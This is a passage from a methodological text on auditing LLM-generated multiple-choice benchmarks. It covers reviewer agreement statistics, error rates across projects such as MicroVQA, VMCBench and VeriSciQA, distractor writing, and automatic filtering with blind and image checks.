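The fullest account of disagreement between reviewers comes from a text-only project. Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy LLMs?*, built a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about UK government health guidance, with seven options each. Two experts read a random sample of 150 items from an early version of the pipeline, when the generator was Llama-3, an open model from Meta. They gave each item the first of five labels that applied:

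1. valid question and options
2. ambiguous question, for example one that does not name the disease
3. ambiguous options
4. incorrect answer
5. several equally correct answers

The experts agreed on 81% of the items, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.39. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 69%, which is high because both experts passed most items.

The two experts disagreed on 28 or 29 of the 150 items. A panel of those two and a third expert then settled every dispute, and about 16% of the items, or roughly 24, were labeled invalid in the end. The two experts had disagreed on more items than the panel rejected. If only one of them had reviewed the batch, the reported error rate could have been quite different depending on which one it was.

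Harris and colleagues used the settled labels to test an automatic error detector, also built on Llama-3. It flagged 44% of the items, and discarding them all would have cut the share of invalid items from about 16% to about 8%. For 150 items, these percentages imply that the detector caught about 17 of the 24 invalid items, missed seven, and wrongly flagged about 49 valid ones. Losing valid items is tolerable because a generator can easily write more, but the missed items matter more. Seven invalid items among the remaining 84 gives an interval of 4% to 16% for the invalid share, so the halving is a rough estimate. Harris and colleagues call for further testing.

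They then improved the prompt and moved to the newer Llama-3.3-70B. Experts read a new random sample of 800 items from the finished benchmark of 8,090. Pairs of reviewers read the first 150, and the whole group discussed each disagreement. The same reviewers then split the other 650, with one reader per item. They judged 5.5% of the 800 items invalid, with an interval of 4.1% to 7.3%.

In most of these invalid items, a distractor was as good an answer as the key. A well-informed model has about an even chance of choosing the key on such an item, so Harris and colleagues put the highest score one could reasonably expect at about 97%, counting all the valid items (94.5%) and half of the rest. The models they tested averaged about 60% on the invalid items, which fits that explanation.

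The newer generator is only one of several changes that could explain the fall from 16% to 5.5%. The prompt had also changed, the detector had already removed some bad items, and the reviewers used a different rubric. The new rubric had an "acceptable" category, which counted as valid and allowed some missing context.

### Items written by newer models

Two audits from autumn 2026 cover items by more recent generators. One of them, *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), is again text-only. It used GPT-5.4 to write four-option questions that a model answers by following citations from one computer-science paper to others. GPT-5.4 produced 1,651 candidates, and automatic filters removed 573. Seven graduate students from the research group then read the remaining 1,078, one reader per item, and flagged 116. The lead author rechecked the flagged items, removed 35 and kept 81.

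The reasons for retiring the 35 were mixed:

| Reason | Items |
|---|---|
| Software had extracted the cited paper's text badly | 12 |
| The question barely used one of the papers it was supposed to need | 6 |
| Trivial or poor question | 6 |
| The answer did not address the question | 6 |
| Other, such as a misquotation or a second defensible option | 5 |

A third of these failures came from the software that prepared the papers rather than from GPT-5.4's writing. If the audit had recorded only that questions were "faulty", the builders would have tried to fix the wrong thing.

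The procedure probably understates the error rate. The lead author reread the items the students had flagged, which corrects false alarms, but nobody systematically reread the 962 items they had passed. At least a few of those were bad, because a later check of the evidence labels led the lead author to drop five more items, some because the released text of the cited paper was missing. The students also worked quickly, with a median of 88 seconds per item, and used a guide in which GPT-5.4 broke down the answer and checked it against the papers. Such a guide saves time, but a reviewer who starts from the generator's own account may accept its mistakes. Each item had only one reader, so there is no agreement figure to help judge how serious this problem was.

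The other audit concerns real scientific figures. In *PlotGround*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 to write questions about plots in biology preprints whose authors had released the underlying data. A typical question asks for the mean head-twitch count at a given dose. The models found the table behind each plot and computed the answer from it, so the answer does not depend on anyone reading values off the plot. They rejected any plot they could not reconstruct with simple operations, and kept only 3,894 of the 22,541 panels they examined.

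People then checked all 1,205 resulting questions and kept 1,119, so 7.1% failed even after this strict selection. They also found eight figures whose plotted values disagreed with the authors' own data. For such figures, the answer key can be wrong for the picture even when the generator's calculation is correct.

### Why these error rates cannot be ranked

Set side by side, the audits seem to show steady progress from 37% to 3%:

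| Items | Generator and earlier checks | What counted as a fault | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from ArXivQA | GPT-4V, 2024; format check only | Contradicts the figure, mistakes its purpose, does not need it, or needs outside knowledge | 37% |
| 708 about researchers' own figures | GPT-4o, 2026; simple filters on answers and duplicates | A researcher behind the figure rejects the answer | 15.0% |
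| 150 on public health, text-only | Llama-3, 2025; early pipeline | Ambiguous question or options, wrong key, or several equally good answers | About 16% |
| 800 on public health, text-only | Llama-3.3, 2025; error detector | Unanswerable, misleading options or a structural flaw, with minor ambiguity allowed | 5.5% |
| 1,205 on biology plots | Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, 2026; strict choice of plots | Item fails a manual check | 7.1% |
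| 1,078 on cited papers, text-only | GPT-5.4, 2026; filters removed 573 | A student flags the item and the lead author retires it | 3.2% |

The years are those of publication, except for ArXivQA, where the year is that of the collection.

Which model's questions look better depends on how a faulty question is defined. By the figures above, 15% of GPT-4o's questions are faulty, against 37% of GPT-4V's. But the 37% includes items whose answers are true. The category closest to "wrong answer" in the ArXivQA audit is the 19% of items that contradict the figure, and its interval of 13% to 28% includes GPT-4o's 15%. If both sets had to test figure reading, GPT-4V's would look better, because at least 45% of GPT-4o's questions can't be answered from the figure and caption alone.

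The rate also depends on when reviewers check the items. In the citation benchmark, students flagged 10.8% of the items they read, and the lead author removed 3.2% of the items the students had read. In total, the project removed 39% of its first candidates to reach the final 1,011 items. That is close to the ArXivQA figure but measures something different, since automatic filters discard sound items along with bad ones.

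The error rate from a single audit can vary depending on which errors are counted. For *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026), a benchmark about plant images, an expert audited 500 images that earlier reviewers had not flagged. The expert found some error in 3.8% of them, but only 0.2% had an error serious enough to change the recommended treatment.

Average ratings are even harder to compare with error rates. Li and colleagues also had raters score 200 ArXivQA items from 1 to 5, and factual correctness averaged 3.96. That average could come from a merely imperfect set in which nearly every item scored 4, or from one that is unusable as a test because 26% of the items scored 1 and the other 74% scored 5.

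The lower error rates in the newer audits come from projects that computed their answer keys or filtered heavily before anyone read the questions, so these rates do not show that models now make ten times fewer errors. Neither audit of questions from the newest 2026 generators measures how often such a model errs when given only a figure, as GPT-4V was.

### Running the review

**Drawing the sample.** The items should be drawn at random from everything the generator produced or, if the aim is to describe the finished benchmark, from everything that survived the filters. A hand-picked sample can find faults efficiently but can't be used to estimate how common they are. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, had experts read the 20 questions that models most often got wrong, mixed at random with 20 that every model got right. The experts wanted to revise or remove 16 of the hard questions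 and five of the easy ones. Those 21 out of 40 don't show that half the benchmark is faulty, because the experts did not read the 340 or so questions in between.

One misunderstood axis can spoil every item about a figure, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. If each figure supplies m items and r is the correlation between faults on the same figure, the effective sample size is roughly

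n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 100 items, five per figure and r = 0.2, this is about 56. Drawing one item per figure avoids the problem.

Reviewers need written definitions before they start, with an example of each error and a rule for questions with more than one. The public-health reviewers used the first label that applied, so an ambiguous question with a wrong answer key counted only as ambiguous. This makes the category counts add up, but leaves some wrong answer keys uncounted. When the repair depends on the type of error, it is better to let reviewers mark every error. The definitions should also state what the test-taker will see, because that determines whether missing context is an error.

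Li and colleagues' guidelines described what deserves a score of 1, 3 or 5. Their ten raters could begin only once their agreement on practice questions, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, reached 0.5 on every scale. Practice questions should stay out of the final count because the raters have discussed them.

Calibrated reviewers still need to know the subject. Two careful readers could agree on the wrong answer to the dose-response question about potency, but a pharmacologist would catch the mistake.

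Two reviewers should check each item without knowing each other's verdict or, if several generators are being compared, which one wrote the item. It also helps if they answer the question before seeing the key. Li and colleagues' raters and the students who read the citation questions could all see the marked answer, which makes it easier to accept a doubtful key. At the students' median of 88 seconds per item, reading 400 items twice takes about 20 hours of work in total.

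When most items pass, the choice of agreement statistic makes a large difference. Suppose two reviewers both pass 94 of 100 items, both reject one, and disagree on five, of which one reviewer rejects two and the other rejects three. They agree on 95% of the items. Cohen's kappa is 0.26, with chance agreement estimated at 93%. *Multimodal QUD* uses a version of kappa with chance agreement fixed at 50% for two labels, which gives 0.90. *Thinking Like a Botanist* uses Gwet's AC1, which gives 0.95, with chance agreement estimated at 7% here. Because the same judgements can produce such different values, a report should include the counts of joint passes, joint rejections and disagreements.

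When two reviewers disagree about an item, a third expert or a discussion among all the reviewers should settle it. Rereading some of the items that both reviewers passed is also worthwhile, because rereading only the rejected items can lower the measured error rate but never raise it.

False alarms can also inflate the measured error rate when faults are rare. If 50 of 1,000 items are faulty, a reviewer who catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the sound items will flag 40 faulty items and about 48 sound ones. The apparent error rate is then nearly 9% instead of 5%. A confidence interval does not correct for this, because it accounts only for random variation in which items are sampled.

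The published error rate should describe the items before any repairs, and should come with the number of items read, the number found faulty, the definition of a faulty item and the confidence interval. Correcting the faulty items in a sample of 100 leaves any errors in the thousands of unread items. If the pilot leads to a new prompt or a new generator, the old rate no longer applies and the builders need a fresh sample, as Harris and colleagues drew for their finished benchmark. If people have read every item, as in the biology-plot project, there is no sampling error, and the remaining uncertainty is about the reviewers' mistakes.

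## Writing wrong options that do not give the answer away

Scientists usually write a question and its answer, and someone else has to invent the wrong options. For MicroVQA, Burgess and colleagues first tried the zero-shot method, in which they gave a GPT model each biologist's question and answer, without the microscope image, and asked it to rephrase the question and add five incorrect options. GPT-4o then scored 93% on the resulting questions without seeing any images, although most of the biologists' questions clearly need one.

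The 93% comes from the paper's main text. An appendix table gives 82.7%, and Burgess and colleagues give 90% on their project page. All three figures are far above the 17% expected from guessing among six options. In the appendix table, GPT-4o scored 85.1% with the images, only 2.4 percentage points higher than without them.

To test whether the questions were easy in themselves, the team gave GPT-4o some of the original questions without options. It rarely produced a good answer, so the questions were easy to answer mainly because of their options.

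### How the text gives the answer away

Burgess and colleagues found three kinds of language shortcut, which they illustrate with a picture of a green field and a question about the color of the grass. A *visual giveaway* is a description of the image in the stem, as in "What color is the green grass?" A *weak distractor* is an option that general knowledge rules out, such as pink. A visual giveaway or a set of weak distractors lets a model answer without the image. *Language bias* is a model's tendency to guess whatever is most common, which here is green. That guess fails if the grass in the picture is brown, so a question open to language bias can still need its image.

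In the biology questions, spotting a weak distractor often required some knowledge of the subject. One question asked about processes inside a virus, but one distractor named a process that happens only on the surface, so a model could rule it out without using the image.

The distractors were also too short, averaging 0.46 times as many tokens (the word pieces that language models read) as the correct answer. The biologists' original answers averaged 52 tokens and often included qualifications, whereas the invented alternatives tended to be vague. Someone who knew no biology could probably have done well by choosing the longest option.

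Questions written by people can also give the answer away. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) tested models on medical exam questions, including some without images. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given only the five options for these text-only questions, it picked the correct one 42.9% of the time, against 20% for guessing. This may be because the options can reveal what the question was, for instance when the task is to find the one true statement.

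Language models can write options that do not give the answer away. *SciCustom* (2026) describes a check of 500 generated science questions in which Claude Opus 4.6 saw the options and a simplified question but not the supporting context. It scored 22%, which is close to chance.

Options also affect a model that can see the image. Roh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BUZZY*, compared the probabilities that small open models gave to each option with and without the image. When a model answered correctly, the image had usually shifted the probabilities a good deal. When it answered wrongly, they had stayed closer to what the text alone suggested. The team then scored each option as

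score with image − 0.5 × score without image

and chose the highest. This raised average accuracy across five benchmarks for all five models they tested. For Qwen3.5-9B on SciFIBench, the figure-and-caption benchmark, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 58.0%. A distractor that sounds right can evidently draw a model away from what the picture shows. That makes it a useful distractor, provided the picture really does rule it out.

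### Learning the format from 50 examples

Burgess and colleagues repaired their questions in two stages. In the first, a physician-scientist trained in writing medical board exams converted 50 of the biologists' questions by hand, following the standards of the US National Board of Medical Examiners. The team then used DSPy, a program that searches for better prompts, to find one that would turn the other questions into similar items. Another model, o1-mini, scored the trial outputs on whether they kept the original meaning, which counted most, and on whether they followed the exam format and avoided extra information that could hint at the answer.

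The new prompt largely fixed the length problem, with distractors averaging 0.87 times as many tokens as the key. The same o1-mini judge rated 96% of items as keeping their meaning, up from 89% with the simple prompt, and all of them as following the format, up from 70%. Those percentages probably overstate the prompt's quality, since DSPy had optimized it to score well with that judge.

The items were still easy, however: with the image, GPT-4o scored 79.7% on the stage 1 items and 85.1% on the zero-shot ones. Options of equal length can still be implausible, and stage 1 deliberately kept the biologists' wording, including protein names and descriptions of what the image showed.

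### One item through the RefineBot loop

Stage 2 is RefineBot, a loop in which GPT-4o tries to answer an item without its image. If it succeeds, it explains how and rewrites the item so that the same strategy no longer works. One published example uses an electron microscope image of a mouse neuron that makes mHTT, the human protein that causes Huntington's disease. The question asks what most likely caused the anomalous "eye-ball" shaped features in the top left corner. The correct answer is ice contamination from the liquid nitrogen used to prepare the sample. The wrong options are clumps of the mHTT protein, vesicles formed as the neuron develops, and artifacts of too much heavy-metal stain.

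In the answering step, GPT-4o receives only the text. It chooses ice, reasoning that protein clumps usually have irregular shapes, vesicles are too ordinary to be called anomalous, and ice can form circles. This answer is correct, so the loop continues.

**Reflecting.** In the same conversation, GPT-4o is told that its answer was right and asked how it chose that answer without the image. Its response lists the cues "eye-ball" and "anomalous", general knowledge of microscope artifacts, and elimination of the other options.

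**Rewriting.** A new prompt supplies this conversation, along with those from any earlier rounds, and asks for a version that defeats these strategies without changing the question's meaning. The rewriter may change the distractors freely. The result is:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the stem | "Eye-ball" shaped, anomalous, in the top left corner | Distinct, spherical, atypical |
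| Key | Ice contamination | Ice contamination |
| Distractors | Clumps of mHTT protein; vesicles; staining artifacts | Cellular waste; air bubbles from fixing the sample in place; inclusion bodies made of clumped protein; changes during cell division |

GPT-4o checks whether the new question and answer key mean the same as the old ones. If they do, the new version goes back to the answering step, for up to five rounds in total. If not, the run stops, because the team found that further rewriting only made the distortion worse.

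An item passes only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both answer it incorrectly without the image, in tests with two random seeds. Otherwise the loop restarts with another seed. Some items never pass and keep their stage 1 wording.

The rewritten ice question is better but not perfect. Inclusion bodies are an excellent distractor because mHTT is known for forming them, and only the image can rule them out. Cell division is a poor distractor because mature neurons do not divide. The new stem also omits where to look, which would matter if the image contained other round features.

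A more serious gap is that the meaning check covers the two stems and the two keys but not the distractors, and GPT-4o does not receive the image at this step either. No step in the loop would therefore catch a distractor that is just as good an answer as the key.

The biologists each reviewed the final versions of their own questions, taking about five minutes per question, and made the smallest changes that would correct any problem. Burgess and colleagues report that distractors that were better answers than the intended one were very rare among the 1,042 questions. But the reviewers already knew the intended answer, and often the experiment behind it. The biologist who wrote the ice question may find it obvious that the features are ice, while another microscopist could see two reasonable explanations.

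### What the rewriting changed

RefineBot made the test much harder for every model:

| Model | Zero-shot, no image | Zero-shot, with image | Stage 1, with image | Final, with image | Final, no image | Final, options only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 85.1% | 79.7% | 46.8% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% | 91.4% | 82.2% | 51.7% | 46.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.4% | 88.5% | 79.1% | 51.1% | 47.2% | 36.8% |
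| o1 | – | – | 81.6% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 37.7% |
| Pixtral Large | – | – | 80.1% | 49.8% | 46.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | – | – | 75.6% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 34.3% |

Guessing would yield 22.0% on the final items. (The paper's main results give GPT-4o 45.6% rather than 46.8%.)

The models used in the loop tended to lose more accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 41% of its stage 1 value and o1's by 35%. However, Pixtral Large, which was not used in the loop, lost slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was. Burgess and colleagues consider the bias modest and suggest using more models as evaluators in future versions.

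The final columns are less encouraging, because o1 still scored 49.2% without the image, only 3.6 points below its score with the image. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44.0% from the options alone, gained 2 points when the question was added, and gained about 6 more with the image. Claude's high score is odd, because an item passed the loop only if Claude failed it. The items that kept their stage 1 wording may partly explain the score. Chance may also contribute, because a model that fails an item with two seeds can succeed with a third.

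From the zero-shot questions to the final ones, Claude's score fell 42 points without the image and 40 with it, while Gemini's fell 35 without it and 37 with it. If RefineBot had only removed shortcuts, we would expect the scores without the image to fall much further than the scores with it.

Burgess and colleagues defend the items by arguing that a correct blind answer may be a lucky guess about something that only the image can settle, as with the grass. They also argue that the blind test reveals little about the half of the questions that the models got wrong, which may be the ones that require reading the image accurately. They have some direct evidence on those questions from three biomedical experts, who studied 30 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers, spending at least 45 minutes on each, and attributed half of them mainly to misreading the image. In one case, Claude mistook stress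 granules (clumps of RNA and protein that form in stressed cells) for ribosomes, which are smaller and more regular. The experts attributed another 30% to gaps in knowledge and most of the rest to applying a general principle too broadly.

This is a reasonable defense of the questions, but if o1 could get 49.2% without the microscope images, its score of 52.8% is very weak evidence of how well it reads them.

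### Building distractors from likely mistakes

Teachers writing multiple-choice tests often work out what answer a student would get by making a particular mistake, and offer it as an option. Zhang and colleagues automated this approach in AutoConverter, which uses GPT-4o for every role.

Five *proposers* each suggest distractors based on one type of error: misunderstanding a concept, misreading the image, faulty reasoning, mishandling data, or being misled by the wording of the question. Each receives the image, question and answer, and gives a reason for every distractor it suggests. A *reviewer* comments on whether the suggestions are plausible and hard enough, and the proposers revise them. A *selector* then picks the three most challenging.

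One geometry question shows a circle whose diameter is the longest side of a right triangle, and the task is to find the radius. The other two sides are 8 and 15 inches, so the diameter is 17 and the correct answer is 8.5. AutoConverter's wrong options are 23, from adding the two sides, 17, from forgetting to halve the diameter, and 9.5, from halving it incorrectly. Each wrong option matches a specific mistake, so a model's wrong answer may reveal what went wrong.

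When several models propose distractors, giving each one different instructions probably matters more than which models are used. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that distractors from different language models resembled one another but generally not the ones people had written. Asking several models for "good distractors" may therefore add little variety.

AutoConverter's steps up to this point are meant only to make the item hard. Next, a *correctness checker* compares the distractors with the key and rates the item from 1 (ambiguous, or more than one right answer) to 5 (almost certainly only one right answer). If the rating is below 4, a *refiner* revises the distractors using the checker's comments, for at most three rounds.

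Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the system on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, by replacing the original distractors and having four small open models answer:

| Distractors | Average accuracy | Checker's mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 41.8% | 4.59 |
| One simple prompt | 46.0% | 4.59 |
| AutoConverter | 40.7% | 4.69 |
| AutoConverter without the reviewer | 42.7% | 4.64 |
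| AutoConverter without the question-wording proposer | 44.2% | 4.65 |
| AutoConverter without the checker and refiner | 37.8% | 4.28 |

AutoConverter's options were clearly harder than those from the simple prompt and about as hard as the human-written ones. Its 1.1-point advantage over the human-written options comes mostly from the weakest model, PaliGemma-3B, whose accuracy dropped by 5.6 points. The strongest of the four models, Qwen2-VL-7B, did slightly better on AutoConverter's options than on the human-written ones.

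### How far to trust the checker

Zhang and colleagues then applied AutoConverter to 9,450 questions from 20 existing datasets to make the benchmark VMCBench. Six doctoral students reviewed 2,400 of the resulting questions, including every one the checker had rated below 5.

| Checker's rating | Items | Items read by people | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 103 | 51% |
| 2 | 162 | 162 | 51% |
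| 3 | 399 | 399 | 63% |
| 4 | 635 | 635 | 84% |
| 5 | 8,151 | 1,101 | 95% |

The ratings are informative, although items rated 1 were no worse than those rated 2, and about half of the items with either rating were fine. The table's 5% error rate at the top rating covers all 20 datasets. The paper also gives a rate of 3% for three of them (MMMU, MathVista and AI2D).

A 5% error rate among 8,151 items means about 410 faulty ones, compared with roughly 380 among all the items with lower ratings. So more than half of the faulty items were probably ones the checker had rated safe. The team deleted every faulty item the students found, which left 9,018. Nobody had read roughly 7,050 of those, and at the same error rate about 350 of them would be faulty, or about 4% of the finished benchmark.

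The students traced 59% of all the errors they found to wrong answers in the original datasets rather than to AutoConverter. Zhang and colleagues estimate that with correct source answers, only about 2% of the top-rated items would have errors. The checker takes the source answer as given, so it can't be expected to catch a wrong one.

### When a harder question is a worse one

The last row of the MMMU table shows that without the checker and refiner, the items were the hardest in the table but also had the worst correctness rating. Judging the system by difficulty alone would therefore favor leaving out the components that help keep the answer key correct. Restoring them raised average accuracy by 2.9 points, presumably in part because they removed distractors that were also correct.

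The dose-response plot shows how such a distractor gets through an adversarial loop. Compound A works at lower concentrations, while B reaches a higher maximum. Suppose the item asks which statement the curves support, and the key is that A reaches half of its maximum effect at a lower concentration than B. One weak distractor says that neither compound affects the enzyme. To make it more tempting, a rewriter might replace it with "B inhibits the enzyme more than A at 1,000 nM", which is true, so the item now has two correct answers. A model without the plot may well choose the new distractor, and the loop counts that as a success. The meaning check also passes because the stem and key are unchanged. If the distractor said 10 nM instead, it would be false and the item would be sound, but a model without the plot would find it just as hard to reject.

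Even if the rewriter seldom creates a second correct answer, the loop is more likely to keep the questions where it does, because it keeps questions the evaluator gets wrong. Suppose that 5 of 100 rewritten questions have a second correct answer, and that the evaluator misses the keyed answer on 80% of those but on only 40% of the other 95. Then 4 faulty questions and 38 sound ones pass, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to nearly 10%.

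*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) raised similar concerns about earlier text-only tests. In experiments with 18 models, selecting questions that a model got wrong made the tests harder, but it also increased the proportion of questions on which human annotators disagreed. The tests appeared to be especially hard for the model used to build them.

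Once a model can solve most of the sound questions in a benchmark, the ones it still gets wrong are mostly faulty. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts, is an extreme example. Its organizers rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 202 of the text-only physics questions, and experts reviewed those on which it was marked wrong. By the paper's totals, it was marked wrong on 98, and 86 of those were errors in the benchmark. This does not mean that most of the exam is faulty. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found 16 with wrong or physically impossible reference answers.

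### Is MicroVQA hard or ambiguous?

People did no better than the models on MicroVQA. Biologists who had written questions for it each answered about 100 questions by other writers and scored 50.3% overall. They had three minutes per question and could use the internet but not a language model. Burgess and colleagues attribute the low score to specialization, since someone who studies sperm motility may know little about cryo-electron microscopy.

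Ambiguity can't be the main reason. As in the public-health benchmark, a well-informed person loses only half a mark on average on an item with two equally good answers, so nearly all the items would have to be ambiguous to bring the score down to 50%. Specialization and the time limit must account for most of the shortfall. However, ambiguity in a fifth of the items would lower the score by only about 10 points, and we can't tell from a score of 50.3% whether that happened. Comparing biologists' scores inside and outside their own specialties would be a much better test.

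The review of Claude's 30 wrong answers is some evidence that the questions have only one correct option. The experts attributed all 30 to the model, and after 45 minutes on an item they would probably have noticed a second correct option. However, they were asked to classify the model's mistakes, not to audit the questions, and 30 items are too few to rule out occasional faults.

There is also good evidence that models do poorly on microscope images even when the correct answer is not in doubt. *MicroCLIP* (2026) describes a small test in which GPT-6 chose a combination of cell structure and cell line from ten candidates. It got 12 of 30 images right in one set and 10 of 30 in another. The MicroCLIP model, which was trained to match microscope images with text, got 30 and 27, so the images contained the necessary information. This makes it more plausible that MicroVQA's images helped the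 older models so little because those models could not interpret them.

Scores on MicroVQA have risen since its release. The March 2026 report on the scientific model *Intern-S1-Pro* gives these results:

| Model | MicroVQA score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 53.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro scores nearly 19 points higher than the biologists, which fits the idea that the questions reward broader knowledge than any one specialist has. The gap does not show that the model reads the images better. Burgess and colleagues warned that later models might find shortcuts that GPT-4o had missed, and proposed running RefineBot again with a newer model if that happened. A blind test of Gemini 3 Pro, without the images, would help show how much it relies on them. A score in the high 60s would mean it mostly uses the text,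 while one near 47% would mean the images now contribute a great deal.

Training on similar questions can raise the score too. According to *MicroVQA++* (2025), a model with only 4 billion parameters matched the strongest commercial models on MicroVQA after training on a related set of microscopy questions. The model may have learned more about microscopy or picked up the question writers' habits.

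### Keeping distractors both wrong and tempting

*Proof2Hybrid* (2025), which covers text-only mathematics, rejects distractors that are too convincing as well as those that are too weak. Several models judge whether each candidate distractor is true or false, and the system keeps it only if more than half of the verdicts are "false" and at least two are "true". With 20 verdicts, that means between 11 and 18 must be "false". The first condition removes distractors that may be ambiguous or correct, and the second removes those that are too easy to rule out.

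The upper limit on plausibility will reject some distractors that are false but that most models believe. These would make the best questions, so it is better to have an expert read the rejected distractors than to discard them automatically.

For questions about images, the judges of each wrong option need to see the image, which RefineBot's judges do not. A second expert from the same field should also explain what in the image rules out each wrong option. For the ice question, the expert would have to explain why the round features can't be air bubbles. If nothing in the image rules out air bubbles, that option must be removed, no matter how many models choose it.

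## Filtering questions automatically

An expert needs several minutes to explain what rules out each wrong option. That is practical for a thousand questions but not for a quarter of a million, so for large question sets, models discard most candidates before anyone reads them.

Automatic filters mostly combine three checks. A *source check* gives a model the text used to generate the question and tests whether that text leads to the correct answer. A *blind test* gives a model the question without the image and keeps the question if the model fails to answer correctly. An *image check* gives a model the question with the image and keeps the question if the model answers correctly.

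VeriSciQA uses all three. Its builders also read samples of what each check rejected, which shows how many good items the filtering costs.

### How VeriSciQA writes and checks an item

Li and colleagues start from the paragraphs of a paper that cite a figure, because these usually explain what the authors want readers to see in the figure. A program finds the paragraphs by searching the paper's source file for the figure's label. DeepSeek-V3 then breaks them into separate claims, each beginning "The figure shows", and turns each claim into a question and an answer key without access to the figure. It may skip claims that are too vague, such as "The figure shows the workflow of self-supervision", which contains nothing to ask about.

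GPT-4o is given the figure, caption, question and correct answer, and adds three distractors. A program then shuffles the options so that their order doesn't reveal the correct answer.

One of the items that survived is about a chart of precision and recall, two measures of how well a classifier works, at different thresholds. It asks which threshold gives the best balance between them and offers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The key is 0.4. To stay in the set, the item had to pass three checks:

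1. **Source check.** DeepSeek-V3 reads the paragraphs, the question and the options, and must pick out 0.4 as the only answer. If it finds that the text does not settle the question, the item fails.
2. **Blind test.** DeepSeek-V3 gets only the caption, question and options. The caption names the two curves but gives no values. If DeepSeek-V3 does not choose 0.4, o4-mini takes the same test, and the item passes only if both models miss the key.
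3. **Image check.** o4-mini now gets the figure too, answers three times, and must choose 0.4 at least twice. The curves cross near 0.4, so a careful reader can find the answer.

A question passes the filter only if o4-mini answers it incorrectly without the figure and correctly with it. Unless this happens by luck, the figure must have made the difference. The model gets the caption both times because test-takers also receive it.

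A faulty item can still pass all three checks. Another item asks at what magnitude the number of stars near the center of the galaxy starts to fall. Magnitude measures brightness, and fainter stars have higher numbers. The options are "greater than" 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the answer marked correct is "greater than 16". But anything greater than 16 is also greater than 14 and 12. o4-mini's stored reasoning puts the start of the decline at about 15, which if anything favors "greater than 14". The models evidently guessed the intended option, and none of the checks tests whether another option is also defensible.

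### What the checks removed

The pipeline processed 44,345 papers. The table shows what remained after each step, and how many rejected candidates Li and colleagues judged usable in a random sample.

| Step | Remaining | Usable candidates in a sample of rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting claims | 680,877 claims | – |
| Writing the question, key and distractors | 261,116 items | 7 of 30 claims |
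| Source check | Counted with the blind test | 14 of 50 items |
| Blind test | 55,372 items | 17 of 50 items |
| Image check | 20,272 items | 9 of 50 items |

Only 3% of the claims led to an item in the final set. Each kept item took about 59 calls to DeepSeek-V3, 13 to GPT-4o and nine to o4-mini. It took about 13 GPT-4o calls because the pipeline wrote about 13 items for each one it kept, and every item needed distractors.

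Of the items the blind test rejected, 34% were usable, the highest share for any filter. Li and colleagues attribute this to lucky guesses. If two models guess at random among four options, there is a 44% chance that at least one picks the correct answer, which is enough to remove the item. Requiring several correct blind answers would remove fewer usable items but keep more that can be answered from the text alone.

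The image check rejected 35,100 items. In a sample of 50 of these, 18% were usable, though the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 31%. At 18%, the check rejected about 6,300 good items and 28,800 bad ones, so roughly half of the items that had passed both text checks were faulty. Half of the 50 sampled items contradicted the figure, mostly because DeepSeek-V3 had invented a detail and sometimes because the paper had misdescribed its own figure. Another 16 needed information that only the text contained. A model that writes questions without seeing the figure will often make such mistakes, so this design depends heavily on the final image check.

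Some faulty items must have passed that check too. If o4-mini had guessed on them, at least two of its three answers would have matched the key 16% of the time, and about 5,300 faulty items would have passed, making up a quarter of the final set. The true number is probably much lower, because a figure that plainly contradicts the key gives the verifier a reason to choose another option. But when the answer is only in the text, the verifier may be able to do little more than guess.

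A later test of six models on 2,000 of the kept items also suggests that luck played a part. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 80.5%, ahead of o4-mini. Li and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the set does not simply favor its verifier. But o4-mini missed about a fifth of the items or more, even though it had matched the key at least twice on every one of them during the earlier check. Different prompts or settings may explain part of this. The rest suggests that many items passed the check narrowly, either because they were hard or because they were faulty.

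### Human ratings and the training test

The ten raters who scored 200 ArXivQA items also scored 200 from VeriSciQA and 200 from SPIQA. SPIQA's generator saw both the figure and the paragraphs that cite it, but no verifier checked its answers. The ratings run from 1 to 5:

| Quality | VeriSciQA | SPIQA | ArXivQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure supports the question and answer | 4.49 | 4.19 | 3.96 |
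| The question fits the figure's purpose | 4.35 | 4.34 | 4.06 |
| Answering requires the figure | 4.40 | 4.35 | 4.17 |
| Answering requires nothing from elsewhere in the paper | 4.34 | 4.52 | 4.18 |

VeriSciQA is clearly ahead of SPIQA on factual correctness, which the image check should improve. The differences of 0.01 and 0.05 are too small to be meaningful with 200 items per set. VeriSciQA scores lower than SPIQA on the last quality, self-containment. Li and colleagues explain that some of its questions still rely on details from the paragraphs that are missing from the figure and caption. A verifier that guesses would let this kind of fault through.

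The self-containment comparison with ArXivQA is slightly unequal because raters saw captions with the VeriSciQA questions but not with the ArXivQA ones. This matches how each dataset presents its questions, but part of VeriSciQA's lead may come from the captions alone.

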